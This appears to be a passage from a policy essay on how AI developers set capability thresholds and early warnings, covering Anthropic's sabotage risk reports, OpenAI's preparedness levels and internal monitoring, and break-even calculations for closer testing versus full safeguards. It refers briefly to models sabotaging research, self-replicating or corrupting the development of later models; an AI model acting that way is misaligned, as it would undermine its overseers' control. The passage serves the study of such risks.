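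A company should demote a threshold if it learns that the ability is less dangerous than it feared, and harm from replication may well stay limited. But the evidence has changed since 2024, with success rates rising sharply in Palisade's tests. Those tests used easy targets, so they don't show that the old threshold was right, but they do justify the closer testing that a checkpoint is meant to trigger.

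When Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the tests, Anthropic relied instead on its staff survey and expert judgement. Reaching the warning threshold meant the tests were no longer useful as evidence, but it did not require Anthropic to replace them with better evidence.

Anthropic had prepared for the difficulty of judging whether a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, which is easier to judge. The report on Opus 4.6, published on February 10, 2026, was close to what would have been required if Anthropic had found that the model crossed the research threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy required broader Risk Reports every three to six months.

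A report is a modest safeguard because it cannot stop sabotage by itself, and a company may write one without changing how it uses the model. But writing one makes staff look for ways the model could cause harm, and outsiders can criticise the report, as METR did with Anthropic's February Risk Report.

OpenAI's levels have led to both safeguards and preparation. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in hacking and in biology, found none of them High in AI self-improvement, and adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities. With GPT-6.2, it began preparing for a model that is Critical in biology by working out four scenarios in which such a model could cause harm, according to the passages of its system card that thezvi quotes. A lower level is supposed to work this way, provided that OpenAI finishes the preparation before a model reaches the higher one.

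### Cheap responses first

How early a developer should respond depends on the cost of the response. In the earlier example, a missed capability starts by causing 1 unit of harm a month and goes unnoticed for 12 months. Suppose closer testing costs 0.3 units and would cut the delay to six months if the model had crossed the threshold. If harm doubles every four months, the shorter delay prevents about 30 units, so testing is worthwhile if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1%. If harm stays steady, the shorter delay prevents 6 units, and the break-even probability is 5%. Full safeguards that cost 3 units have the higher break-even probabilities calculated earlier.

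| Response | Break-even probability, steady harm | Act at a reading of | Break-even probability, doubling harm | Act at a reading of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer testing (0.3 units) | 5% | 7.3 hours | 1% | 5.2 hours |
| Full safeguards (3 units) | 20% | 10.7 hours | 7% | 7.9 hours |

The readings again assume a 16-hour threshold, a standard deviation of 0.48 and no other information about the model. The costs are invented, but a response that costs much less relative to the protection it gives should always start earlier. In both cases, testing begins only a little over two months before the full safeguards. Any safeguard that takes longer than that to build must be started earlier, so the warning should also trigger the slow parts of preparation, such as redesigning security.

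Davidson's design is much less gradual, since his warning requires a pause unless strong protections already exist. He wants those protections because models could corrupt the development of later ones well before they speed up research much, and he thinks companies should strengthen the protections as AI contributes more. The warning would require little extra from a company that has done so, but one that hasn't would have to pause, and so would have a strong reason to dispute the measurement.

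Companies can also tie safeguards to what a model can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. A model whose research ability was missed would get the same monitoring as one rated correctly. OpenAI concedes that its new requirements slow releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

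One objection to graded responses is that a warning with no fixed consequence changes nothing, because the developer runs more tests, finds the results unclear and carries on. Considerable evidence supports this objection. As tests became saturated, more subjective evidence replaced them, and Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. In February 2026 thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, supported the model's release but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to judge Opus 5 reliably.

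Fixed consequences also have problems. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because tests chosen that way could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. A severe consequence also gives a company a reason to avoid the finding that would trigger it, or to rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

The sabotage report and OpenAI's response to Astra suggest a way to avoid these problems. In each case the company had stated the trigger and the response in advance, and it acted without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. Two cases are weak evidence, especially as the companies wrote their own rules, but they favour warnings whose consequences are fixed and small. A developer could commit to running a second test within a month, writing a safety case and widening its logging whenever a reading passes the warning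 level. It could keep those measures in place until it had positive evidence that the model was below the threshold, so that an unclear result would not end them. Similarly, Davidson proposes that a company that resumes work after a suspected false alarm should reconsider the decision every month for six months and set a new test or trial that would make it pause again.
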